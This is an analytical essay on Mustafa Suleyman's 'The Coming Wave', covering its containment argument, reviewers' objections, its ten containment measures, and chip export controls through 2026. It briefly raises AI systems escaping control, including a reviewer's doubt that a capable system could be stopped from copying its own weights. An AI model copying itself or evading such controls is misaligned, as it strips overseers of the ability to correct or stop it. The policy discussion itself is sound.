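# The Economist's review of Mustafa Suleyman's "The Coming Wave" and the problem of containing AI

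## What "The Coming Wave" argued in 2023

*The Coming Wave* is about controlling two technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, which means designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones by writing DNA. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, published the book in September 2023 with the writer Michael Bhaskar. They argue that societies must contain these technologies but may well be unable to. The Economist, whose parent company's board included Suleyman, reviewed the book in 2023. It also named the book one of its books of the year, calling it a "cogent look" at how technology could transform the economy and society, and at the risks of misuse and surveillance.

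Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought it in 2014. According to Wiblin's *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a podcast interview from the month the book was published, he moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and started Inflection AI in 2022, which offered a friendly chatbot called Pi. Suleyman, who narrates the book in the first person, was running Inflection when it appeared. He argued against the free release of powerful future models, while conceding to Wiblin that a well-funded founder who does so has "a bit of a total conflict of interest". Bhaskar was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, according to the biographical note with his and Suleyman's own five-point summary of *The Coming Wave*.

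### What containment means

The glossary of Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down technologies. *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), an excerpt from the third chapter, adds that this ability should reach every stage of development and deployment, and that in some circumstances it includes stopping a technology from spreading at all. In the glossary, the "containment problem" is the tendency of technology to spread in waves, with effects that nobody can predict or control. On the book's website, *The Coming Wave*, the phrase means the task of keeping control of powerful technologies, which this tendency makes hard.

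*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay published four months after the book, compares containing AI with the policy of George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union. But Suleyman wants a balance between people and their tools, not between rival powers. He would completely seal off only things like rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) prefers to describe containment as guardrails at many levels, strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe.

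Containment also differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Suleyman thinks alignment is insufficient because somebody has to get it right every time anyone, anywhere, builds a sufficiently powerful system, according to a passage in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a reader's collection of passages from the book.

Suleyman is rather loose about how much control counts as containment. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he named aircraft, which fly everywhere, as a technology that a strict licensing regime had contained. He counts nuclear weapons, which nine countries hold, as only partly contained. So the word covers both keeping a dangerous technology rare and keeping a common one safe, and the historical part of the argument is mostly about rarity.

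### The argument in outline

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads.
2. AI and synthetic biology will spread too, and faster, because four features make them hard to contain and because nearly everyone able to build them has a strong reason to do so.
3. Wide spread brings some chance of catastrophe through malice, accident or loss of control. The chance may be small, but the harm could be enormous.
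4. Control strict enough to remove that chance would require a surveillance state, and giving the technologies up would leave societies unable to solve problems they already have.
5. **Conclusion:** containment looks impossible (from 1 and 2), and people have to achieve a tolerable form of it anyway (from 3 and 4).

Suleyman also says that so few people in power act on this because of what he calls pessimism aversion. This is a claim about his audience, and the five steps don't depend on it.

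### Why technologies spread

The book's historical premise is that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, which Suleyman and Bhaskar call a "seemingly immutable law". Demand leads makers to find cheaper ways to produce a technology, and the lower price brings in more buyers, which repeats the cycle. Suleyman's favourite examples are the printing press and the car. In the 1440s Europe had a single printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and fifty years later it had around 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile in 1885; a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. The passages in Principus also include an example from biology, the fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022.

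Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones such as farming, electricity and the internet that change many kinds of work at once. Æther's *The Coming Wave*, a review in a US Air Force journal, notes that the current wave is the twenty-fifth on this count. (A law drawn from technologies that became foundational is, to some extent, a law drawn from the ones that spread.)

The spread of technology matters because inventors lose control of what they release. Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was dismayed that most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Suleyman calls the worst of these surprises "revenge effects", where a technology works against its original purpose, as when overusing antibiotics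 makes them less effective.

Some societies did try to refuse new technologies. The book's main example is the Ottoman Empire. In a passage quoted on akos.ma, a reader's blog, the sultan tried to ban the printing press, which he saw as an alien Western innovation, because he disliked the prospect of unregulated mass production of knowledge. Æther's reviewer describes the measure more narrowly, as a ban on Arabic writing. The ban eventually failed. survival8's *The Real Problem Isn’t Invention. It’s Containment (Ch3)* (2026), a summary of the same chapter, also lists guilds that smashed industrial machinery, Japan's self-isolation and China's rejection of Western technology. Demand overcame all of these efforts. By this standard, even a long delay counts as a failure, although one of the ten measures at the end of the book aims only for delay.

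Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the premise, because after eighty years only nine countries have them and no terrorist group does. According to survival8, the book attributes this to the cost and difficulty of building a bomb, the horror of what it does, the non-proliferation treaty, and luck. Suleyman was more grudging by January 2024, when he called the weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception" and pointed to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states that want them, and the long record of accidents and close calls.

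Other partial successes include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, and the bans on chemical weapons. Suleyman argues that governments could ban CFCs partly because refrigerator makers had cheaper and safer substitutes, and that armies lose little by giving up chemical weapons, which have limited advantages and many drawbacks. AI is harder to give up because getting ahead in it brings large economic and military gains. The successes therefore involved narrow technologies that people could give up without losing much, and Suleyman acknowledges that none of them stopped a general-purpose technology.

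### Four features and five incentives

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that technologies normally spread, and that four features will make this wave harder to hold back than earlier ones.

Asymmetry means that something small and cheap can do damage far out of proportion to its cost. In the book's example, as retold by the study guide SuperSummary, a group of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers rigged drones with small explosives soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They destroyed vehicles and a supply base and made Russian troops retreat. This group was defending its country, but anyone could use cheap technology this way. Suleyman told Wiblin that future AI models, if companies released them without restriction, would give "state-like powers" to small groups or even individuals.

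Hyper-evolution is improvement at the speed of software, even in fields once limited by the speed of physical work. In 2020, for example, researchers used an AI system to screen 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic, halicin. As more of a field's work moves from the laboratory to computers, regulators have less time to keep up.

An omni-use technology has a great many uses, good and bad. Suleyman contrasts a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, with a computer, which has countless. A government can ban a single-purpose technology outright, but with a general tool it has to block some uses and allow the rest, and people keep finding new ones.

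Autonomy is the capacity to act without a person supervising each step. The book illustrates it with a test in which an AI system gets $100,000 and must make $1 million by trading online. In 2023 Suleyman thought a system might manage this within two years with minor human oversight. But he thought the danger of systems acting against human control was about a decade away, and told Wiblin that the nearer worry was people using AI to do harm at scale. The other three features were therefore already relevant to the threat he considered close, while autonomy was mostly relevant to the later one.

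The first chapter names three incentives to build these technologies: competition between states, money, and an open research culture in which scientists expect to publish what they find. The passages in Principus from the eighth chapter add two more, the need for new technology to deal with problems such as food supply and climate change, and the ego of scientists and founders. Suleyman saw the research culture at DeepMind, where leading researchers deciding whether to join cared a good deal about being free to publish. He gives rivalry between states the most weight. A government could in theory restrain its own companies and laboratories, but it cannot stop rival states from competing. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, commentators called it China's "Sputnik moment" for AI, and China later adopted a national strategy to lead the field by 2030.

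This is also why Suleyman thinks regulation is necessary but too weak by itself. It does not stop determined criminals or accidents. He also writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions", because a state that wants to limit a technology also wants to own the best version of it.

### The dilemma and the narrow path

Suleyman and Bhaskar write that if the technologies spread with little restraint, the results could include huge AI-assisted cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. They grant that each may be unlikely but say that even a slim chance calls for urgent attention.

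A government determined to prevent all of this would have to watch a very large number of people closely, because the dangerous tools will be cheap and widely held. That would end in a system that watches everyone all the time. The two outcomes also reinforce each other. In the passages Principus gives from the twelfth chapter, a disaster sets off public demands for surveillance, and each smaller failure afterwards loosens the checks on the state a little more.

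Suleyman thinks broad moratoriums on the technologies are unlikely, because no state or company will give up such an advantage alone. He also thinks they would be dangerous. Societies that stagnated have tended to collapse, he argues, and today's societies face ageing populations and strained resources that only higher productivity can offset. He allows that some readers might say this third danger creates a "trilemma". The book's glossary includes it in the definition of the dilemma, under which both new technologies and their absence may lead to catastrophe or dystopia.

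The remaining option is the "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure. Suleyman expects it to get narrower as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. Keeping to it depends mostly on the nation-state, but in the third part of the book he argues that the same wave will weaken the nation-state through misinformation, lost jobs, new forms of violence and accidents.

The chapter titles follow this course. Chapter 1 is "Containment Is Not Possible", chapter 12 is "The Dilemma", chapter 13 is "Containment Must Be Possible", and chapter 14 offers ten steps towards it. In chapter 13 Suleyman still judges containment "not possible in our current world". The "must" in that chapter's title means that containment is necessary. If every alternative is unacceptable, people have good reason to try, but it does not follow that they can succeed. The case for success depends on whether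 the ten steps could change the current conditions that make containment fail. Suleyman seems aware of how exposed this leaves him, as he writes in the first chapter that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about the difficulty.

### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman and Bhaskar define pessimism aversion as the tendency of people, "particularly elites", to ignore, downplay or reject narratives they see as overly negative. They call it a variant of optimism bias and think it is especially common in technology circles.

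"The Coming Wave" introduces the idea partly through the story of a talk Suleyman gave a few years after founding DeepMind. His audience was about a dozen leading technology founders and executives on the West Coast of the United States. He warned them of lost privacy, misinformation, cyberweapons and mass unemployment, and closed with a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople carrying clubs and torches. His listeners were unmoved, replying that economic data showed no sign of any of this and that new jobs would replace the old.

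The second story takes place at a seminar on technology risks, held at a well-known university shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience argued that the tools for making DNA were becoming so cheap and easy to use that a single person could soon cause death on the scale of a global catastrophe, or perhaps already could. People shifted in their seats, then objected that some effective control must exist, that such diseases must be hard to create, and that somebody must be able to secure the databases and equipment. Suleyman says he was shaken, but he stayed silent. Afterwards everyone, including Suleyman, went to dinner and chatted as usual. Over the following months he kept asking himself why none of them, himself included, had taken the talk more seriously.

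The story is a believable account of how a room of comfortable people behaves, helped by Suleyman counting himself among the guilty, but it is weaker as evidence about the danger. The objections in that room were partly factual, about how hard the work is and which safeguards exist, and people who raise them out of discomfort can still be right. Suleyman treats the objections as symptoms of that discomfort and does not answer them in the chapter. He does anticipate readers who will find the book overblown and say that change is slower than he thinks and that prophets of doom have a poor record. He replies mostly that he has watched AI advance up close for more than a decade, and he admits in the same passage that he is biased about whether it matters.

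## The Economist's objections and the replies, from 2023

The Economist's review questioned Suleyman's claims that AI and synthetic biology must be contained and that leaders ignore the danger out of pessimism aversion. Searches did not find the review's text, so the detailed objections below come from other reviewers, who are named. For the same reason, it is unknown whether the review mentioned Suleyman's seat on the board of The Economist's parent company.

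### Suleyman's seat on the board

Suleyman had been on The Economist's board since 2019, and elsewhere The Economist was mostly open about it. On 11 September 2023 it filmed him in London debating the historian Yuval Noah Harari for *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (The Economist, 2023). The host, its editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, introduced him as "a fellow director on The Economist board" and said she knew from their board meetings that he was "pushing everyone to go faster". The Economist's (2023) list of the year's best books, published on 1 December, also mentioned his board seat in its entry on *The Coming Wave*. The web page for The Economist's podcast episode about the book, *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*, named the two companies he had founded but did not mention the board.

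The connection gave The Economist a reason to be kind to the book, so it is unlikely to explain a sceptical review. It matters more for the December recommendation, where The Economist disclosed the connection to its readers. The Economist's praise at the front of the paperback matches that recommendation almost word for word, so it doesn't show what the reviewer thought.

### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

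Suleyman ends the first chapter by saying that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" and that for everyone's sake it "must be possible". After he moved to Microsoft, he still called containment "almost impossible in many respects" in an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, and again said that it must be possible.

Taken literally, the two statements lead to a conclusion he doesn't want:

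1. A tolerable future requires containment.
2. Containment is not possible.
3. **Thus:** there will be no tolerable future.

To avoid the third line, Suleyman has to weaken one of the first two. Insisting on the need for containment doesn't make it possible.

The easiest way to resolve the apparent contradiction is to read the second line as a claim about the present. Suleyman writes that containment appears impossible "from where we stand today", which leaves open that people could change the conditions. His case then depends entirely on the ten measures.

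The other repair is to change what "containment" means, and Suleyman does some of this too. When Suleyman and Bhaskar first call containment impossible, they define it as "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the wave. Four pages later they define it as a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for constraining technology at every level. The blogger Wally Boston quotes an even milder definition from the book, in which the mechanisms are for "maintaining societal control of technology". A society could keep that kind of control over a technology that almost everyone owns, as it does with cars by requiring drivers to have licences.

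The shift is plainer in Suleyman's interviews. He told Axios that licensing had contained aircraft, but told Roland Berger that technology "has never been contained". Both statements can be true only if he means different things by "contained". The book's history is mostly about containment in the strong sense of keeping a technology from spreading, while its proposals mostly aim at the weak sense of keeping some control over a technology that has spread.

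Whether weak containment would be enough depends on how many failures a society can survive. Suleyman's favourite model is aviation. In the debate with Harari, he described how flight recorders capture what happened in a serious incident, and how the lessons then go to every competitor in the world. This works because the industry survives each crash and can learn from it. Engineered diseases may kill too many people for anyone to improve the rules through repeated accidents. In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (2023), Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, cites the book's example of a designed virus with a 4% transmission rate and a 50% death rate, which could kill more than a billion people within months.

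So the book seems to need something close to strong containment for pathogens, while weak containment may well be enough for faulty chatbots or misinformation. Suleyman says he would completely seal off only the worst things, but he doesn't make this distinction in the rest of his argument. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong found him mostly "vague about what failure looks like", which makes it hard to say what would count as success.

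Minton Beddoes pressed him on this in the debate, asking what would stop an angry teenager in a small town from using freely available AI to shut down the local hospital. Suleyman said that open-source models were a year to eighteen months behind the best ones, and that the destiny of the technology over two to four decades "has to be proliferation". He said there was "no easy answer". He also denied that calling this spread inevitable contradicted trying to contain centralised power. He is right about that, because a government can license and audit a handful of large developers whatever happens to older models. But licensing those developers would at best delay the teenager's access to a comparable tool.

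Harari saw the difficulty as political. He thought that people could find ways to contain AI if they faced it together, but that containment becomes "almost impossible" in an arms race. When Minton Beddoes asked whether a country should give up capabilities that its rival keeps, Suleyman said that Western countries had to stand behind their values and refuse a race to the bottom. He conceded that United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons had barely produced a definition of them. Harari suggested a coalition of the willing, since some rules, such as a ban on bots that pose as people, protect a country even if others refuse to join. A ban on making dangerous viruses is much less useful if one country stays out, because a virus made there could still spread to the others.

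### Determinism

The columnist John Naughton accused the book of determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and people can only adapt. Several of Suleyman's phrases support the charge. Besides the "seemingly immutable law" of spread, he writes that expansion is "the inherent nature of technology". In the debate he called the growth of AI "an inevitable unfolding over multiple decades".

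Suleyman's position is roughly that the spread of technology is inevitable but its consequences can still be changed. In the first chapter he writes that failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" and depends on the rules and institutions around it. He told Harari that abilities do not simply emerge from AI models, because engineers try to build them in and can build constraints around them. This position is coherent, but the four features he describes make it harder to separate spread from consequences. If a technology is cheap and a single user can do enormous damage with it, its spread determines a large part of the consequences.

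Suleyman's claim about spread also depends on which cases he counts. In *The Coming Wave book review*, Andrew Gregory calls the evidence that containment never works "cherry-picked examples". Suleyman himself gave Harari a counterexample. He said a drone could already fly itself around London, but people had ruled this out, because regulation is partly a cultural process of deciding what is acceptable. Shapiro gives a better example. In 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had altered the DNA of twin girls. He received three years in prison and worldwide condemnation, and Shapiro knew of no similar reports since. Shapiro also pointed to the European Union's plan to prohibit some uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public places. He expected ordinary legal and cultural resistance to slow the most disturbing uses.

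These cases are good evidence that societies can forbid a particular use of a technology even as the technology spreads, but they are weaker evidence about AI as a whole. No country falls behind its rivals by declining to edit embryos, so the case resembles the earlier bans that Suleyman attributes to how little the parties gave up.

Suleyman's defence of his own work is another reason to be wary of the word "inevitable". Asked in the debate why he kept building AI while warning about it, he said that the wave was coming anyway and that his contribution was to show how to build a safe product. That justifies his work only if the work doesn't make the wave come faster or grow larger, which he didn't address. His competitors could likewise justify their work by saying that he would build AI anyway.

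### Whether Suleyman overstates the threat

Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for the Air University journal Æther, found it too alarmist. He accepted that it was well-intentioned and that its ten steps were a starting point, but he wrote that the future is very hard to predict and that the wave "may or may not come to pass".

Some of this is compatible with Suleyman's argument, since he says himself that each catastrophe may be unlikely. But the chance must be large enough to justify the cost of acting, and he never estimates it. Shapiro objects that Suleyman asks for costly measures against "tail risks" (improbable but extreme outcomes) while a climate emergency is already under way. He thinks the real defining challenge is containing carbon. Governments can work on both problems, so the comparison doesn't show that AI deserves no effort, but it does show that the size of a possible disaster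 isn't enough to make AI the top priority.

Shapiro also complained that Suleyman ignored the possibility of another "AI winter", a long period of stalled progress and scarce funding. This objection looks weak now, because AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, when Suleyman wrote that it looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. In *Trapped in the AI echo chamber*, Will Dunn (2023) argued that a program that passes a medical exam has produced acceptable strings of text, whereas being a doctor takes a human mind that can cope with real life. This distinction is somewhat less convincing now that AI systems also carry out long pieces of work. Neither development tells us much about the risk of an engineered pandemic, and nor does the absence of one over the past three years, since both Suleyman and his critics would have expected that.

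Shapiro's sharpest objection is that Suleyman is inconsistent. Suleyman is confident that AI will help solve climate change, so Shapiro asks why it couldn't solve the containment problem too. If the predictions are right, Shapiro writes, people can ignore the proposals, wait a few years and ask "ChatGPT-5, -6, or -7" what to do.

It is a good joke, and I think the answer is mostly about timing and trust. An AI system clever enough to solve containment would already need containing itself, so people would have to rely on its advice before they had good reason to. The obstacle Harari described would also remain. AI might invent a cheaper battery that people buy without agreeing about anything else, but a containment plan works only if rival governments carry it out. Still, Shapiro has found a real imbalance. Cutting emissions also requires politics, and Suleyman worries much less about that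 requirement when he discusses the climate. AI could also make some parts of containment easier, such as finding security flaws or checking whether a company has kept to a rule, and a consistent optimist would give it credit for this.

### What pessimism aversion explains

Suleyman might say that some of these reviewers are showing pessimism aversion, but this reply would explain why they disagree without showing that they are mistaken.

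The first chapter makes the trouble worse by defining the pessimism-aversion trap as a mistake. Suleyman describes it as "misguided analysis" that comes from fear of confronting dark realities. He therefore needs to show that someone's analysis is misguided before applying the label, which then adds only a guess about the cause. He also applies it very widely, writing that pretty much everyone has some version of the reaction and that many of the people he accuses "fully embrace" the criticisms of technology but do nothing about them. If a person can show pessimism aversion by either rejecting the warning or agreeing with it, it is hard to think of anyone except a committed campaigner who would count as evidence against the idea.

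One of Suleyman's own examples shows the problem with this. The technology executives who were unmoved by his presentation had pointed to economic data that showed no sign of the job losses he predicted. The book treats their response as complacency. But when Minton Beddoes raised the same point in the 2023 debate, Suleyman agreed that the evidence so far did not support a threat to jobs. He expected "plenty of work" over the next 10 to 20 years and found the 30 to 50 years ahead too hard to judge. The executives may well have been complacent, but he had come to agree with them about the medium term.

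The same behaviour has other possible explanations. *AI's Wave*, a review by Mitcham and Fuchs that calls the book "ultimately unsatisfying", treats pessimism aversion as motivated reasoning, in which people arrive at the conclusion that suits them. A vivid book might help leaders who look away out of fear to face the facts, but a law or a fine is likelier to work if they look away because the facts would cost them money. The reviewer on LessWrong suggests that a large share of readers will expect the book to be mostly hype and won't look closely. People who have heard many exaggerated claims from technology companies could take that attitude without being afraid.

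Worley doubts that the book will do much to win over leaders who already dislike negative stories, because he finds it repetitive and thinks that arguing the main points so insistently can make it look desperate.

Pessimism aversion may still be real. People can reasonably suspect themselves of it, as Suleyman did after the university seminar on engineered diseases, but citing it is a poor way to answer someone else's objection.

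### Who gains from alarm

Dunn asks what the people giving the warnings might gain. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that his company's products could do "significant harm to the world" unless governments worked with the industry. The market value of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, rose by $34 billion that day. Dunn accepts that the fear may be genuine, but calls it "financially useful", because investors like power even when it is destructive. He adds that companies that present themselves as the only ones able to prevent a crisis can set the terms of their own regulation. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (December 2025), and Philip Ball, in Prospect in 2026, have since raised the same suspicion that firms profit from alarm.

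A one-day rise in a share price is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons. The point about regulation is stronger, because Suleyman admitted to Wiblin that he has a conflict of interest. But a motive for giving a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. Dunn himself found the two risks in the book convincing. The paperback quotes him as saying that politicians "should listen to the warnings" of people like Suleyman. The publisher left out the rest of his sentence: "but they should ask if those warnings could serve more than one purpose."

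In the podcast interview with Wiblin, Suleyman replied that he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist and was reporting the facts as he saw them. He said anyone who thought him wrong should show where the argument fails. The first chapter makes a similar offer to remain "open to refutation". This is a much better answer than the label because critics can act on it. It also commits Suleyman to answering the factual objections from the seminar room.

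### The open warnings of 2026

AI researchers in 2026 fit poorly with the claim that elites tend to ignore or play down dark stories about technology. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that public attention to the risk then surged. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

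Dunn's suspicion that these warnings are marketing also fits poorly, at least in Coxon's case, because Coxon quit and accused the company of irresponsibility. That makes Coxon's sincerity easier to believe, though sincere people can be wrong about the risk.

The glossary's version of Suleyman's claim, in which elites ignore, downplay or reject bad news, describes these researchers badly. It already didn't fit Altman in the Senate, four months before the book came out. The looser version, in which people agree with the warnings but do nothing, is easier to defend, because companies that employ people with these fears still build more powerful systems. But fear of dark thoughts is an odd explanation for the behaviour of someone who publicly states the odds of extinction. The book's chapter on incentives gives a more convincing explanation, which is that companies and states keep going because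 they expect their rivals to. People in that position can recognise the danger and carry on, as Suleyman himself was doing when he wrote the book.

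## The ten containment measures and what became of them, 2023 to 2026

The last chapter of *The Coming Wave* sets out the ten steps, which Suleyman and Bhaskar picture as concentric circles. The innermost circle holds the few people who build the technology, and each wider circle takes in more of society. In the book's order, the steps are:

1. Technical safety: a research programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, a legal minimum for the share of company research budgets spent on safety, tough testing before release, and an off switch. These would make a system less likely to do harm and easier to stop.
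2. Audits: inspectors with a right of access, and teams that attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Without them, outsiders have to take a company's word that its safety measures work.
3. Choke points: stages of production that few firms control, such as advanced chips, the machines that make them, and cloud computing. Governments can slow supply there, which gives regulators and the builders of defences more time.
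4. Makers: developers who accept the job of proving their products safe, and critics who join them and build things. Controls would then be part of the design from the start.
5. Businesses: new kinds of company that tie profit to a social purpose. This would weaken the financial incentive to release things quickly.
6. Government: states that build technology themselves, hire experts, keep a record of harms and license the most capable systems. A licence lets a state refuse a dangerous system before anyone uses it. Suleyman also wants to tax automation, to help support people through the change.
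7. Alliances: a treaty comparable to the one on nuclear weapons, and a new regulator called the AI Audit Authority. If rivals accept the same limits, no country loses by keeping to them.
8. Culture: engineers who admit failures and share the lessons, so that others can fix the same fault before it causes a second accident.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone responsible for the first eight steps.
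10. Coherence: making the other nine steps support each other. This is the narrow path between catastrophe and a surveillance state, which Suleyman says people must walk "forever from here on out".

In the summary published with Wiblin's interview, the last step is instead a move from delay towards a new, fairly stable equilibrium. "The Coming Wave" is less comforting because it treats containment as work that never ends.

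### Why no single step is enough

Each step leaves a gap that another has to fill. An auditor can find a fault but can't make the company fix it. A licensing authority can require a fix, but only in its own country. A treaty could extend the licence to other countries, but treaties take years to negotiate, so governments need choke points to slow AI development in the meantime. The delay does little good unless safety researchers use it.

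Suleyman writes that containment is not something "a government, or even a group of governments, can do alone", since it also needs private companies and different incentives. He thought the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would almost certainly leave gaps. China had stricter draft rules for language models than any Western country, but Western defence officials told him these limits did not extend to national security.

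It is less clear whether all ten steps must succeed or whether each can catch some of what the others miss, so that a few failures are tolerable. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time. Suleyman's description of the measures as a "virtuous circle" suggests that they back each other up, but he also warns that a single misstep could be fatal. The plan is much more promising if a few steps can fail.

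### Are the steps realistic?

Mitcham and Fuchs find something "deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. Their main example is the Apollo programme for safety. They use the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could agree on what counted as success. They argue that international AI safety is a "wicked problem", one where people disagree even about what would count as a solution. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and stop every dangerous project, and they ask whether Suleyman is showing some pessimism aversion himself. They are more favourable to the steps on government and alliances, because European and American lawmakers had already begun to act on them.

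The LessWrong reviewer makes a narrower and more useful version of the Apollo objection. One large, central project might suit areas where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But researchers don't agree on how to give an AI system its goals, and a single project could discourage unusual approaches that might be safer. The reviewer also doubts the book's proposal to limit copying of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because it is hard to see how anyone would stop a capable system from copying its own.

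The same review calls Suleyman's advice "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for the size of the challenge. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* more favorably calls the steps "generally sensible". Both judgments can be right, because a government could sensibly adopt all ten steps and still fail to contain AI.

The third and fourth steps are also in some tension, because choke points are meant to slow development while the fourth step asks more people to take part in it. Wiblin raised this with Suleyman, whose company Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and expected to train a model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Suleyman gave his usual defence that others would build such models anyway. He added that the main danger was the spread of power to many people and that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself.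 A reader of the interview commented that only four or five companies were in the race, so the head of one could at least try to arrange a joint slowdown before calling it hopeless.

Suleyman acknowledges the difficulty. He writes that people who say "we" can fix technology's problems overlook that "there is no functional 'we' here", and he proposes building one. In September 2023 he wrote that nobody had a plan for containment. When Wiblin asked about limiting the release of powerful open models, Suleyman agreed that it was "insanely hard" and accepted a critic's comparison with trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands.

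### How chip controls buy time

Governments have tried harder to use choke points than any of the other steps, and this step is also the easiest to measure. Companies train the best AI models on tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricts sales of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which makes it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips.

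*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, traces the effect on Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Without the best machines, Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, therefore does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300 and half the work of an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei will also make only about 1.5 million chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Together, these gaps give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

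Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia is also getting more computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Satellite images give evidence of the shortage. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment on the buildings, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.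 Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's data page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

A single site can't represent a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed this one. The comparison is still useful because a company that wants to train one very large model needs a lot of chips in one place.

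American controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter that draws on reports in The New York Times and The Information, writes that Beijing has also been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. It is therefore better to judge the controls by what China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On that estimate, withholding the chips would delay China's access to that much computing power by two or three years.

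### How much time they have bought

The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap between the chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills, where the best open model was also Chinese. Both lags are shorter than Suleyman's informal 2023 estimate of a year to eighteen months, so the gap has probably narrowed during three years of chip controls.

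Chinese companies kept up partly by getting around the choke point. They bought smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres abroad, and trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. According to Parekh, Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, and those data centres were vital to training Kimi K3. In October researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, privately put the American lead at about three to six months. They thought it could grow to nine months if American companies prevented distillation completely.

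The controls may have delayed China by more than the remaining three-month lead, because without them it might have drawn level or moved ahead. Nobody can observe that outcome, so estimates of how much the controls have slowed Chinese models are partly guesswork.

Huawei's chips are already good enough for some work. DeepSeek says that its V4.1 Flash model handles substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In DeepSeek's published two-hour sample, the model typically began to answer in about 0.3 seconds and produced roughly 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second. These figures come from the company and describe running a finished model, which is much easier than training a new one. They are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's picture of a severe shortage, but they also show a limit of chip controls.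 The controls can delay the training of a powerful model, but once it exists, people can run it on weaker hardware.

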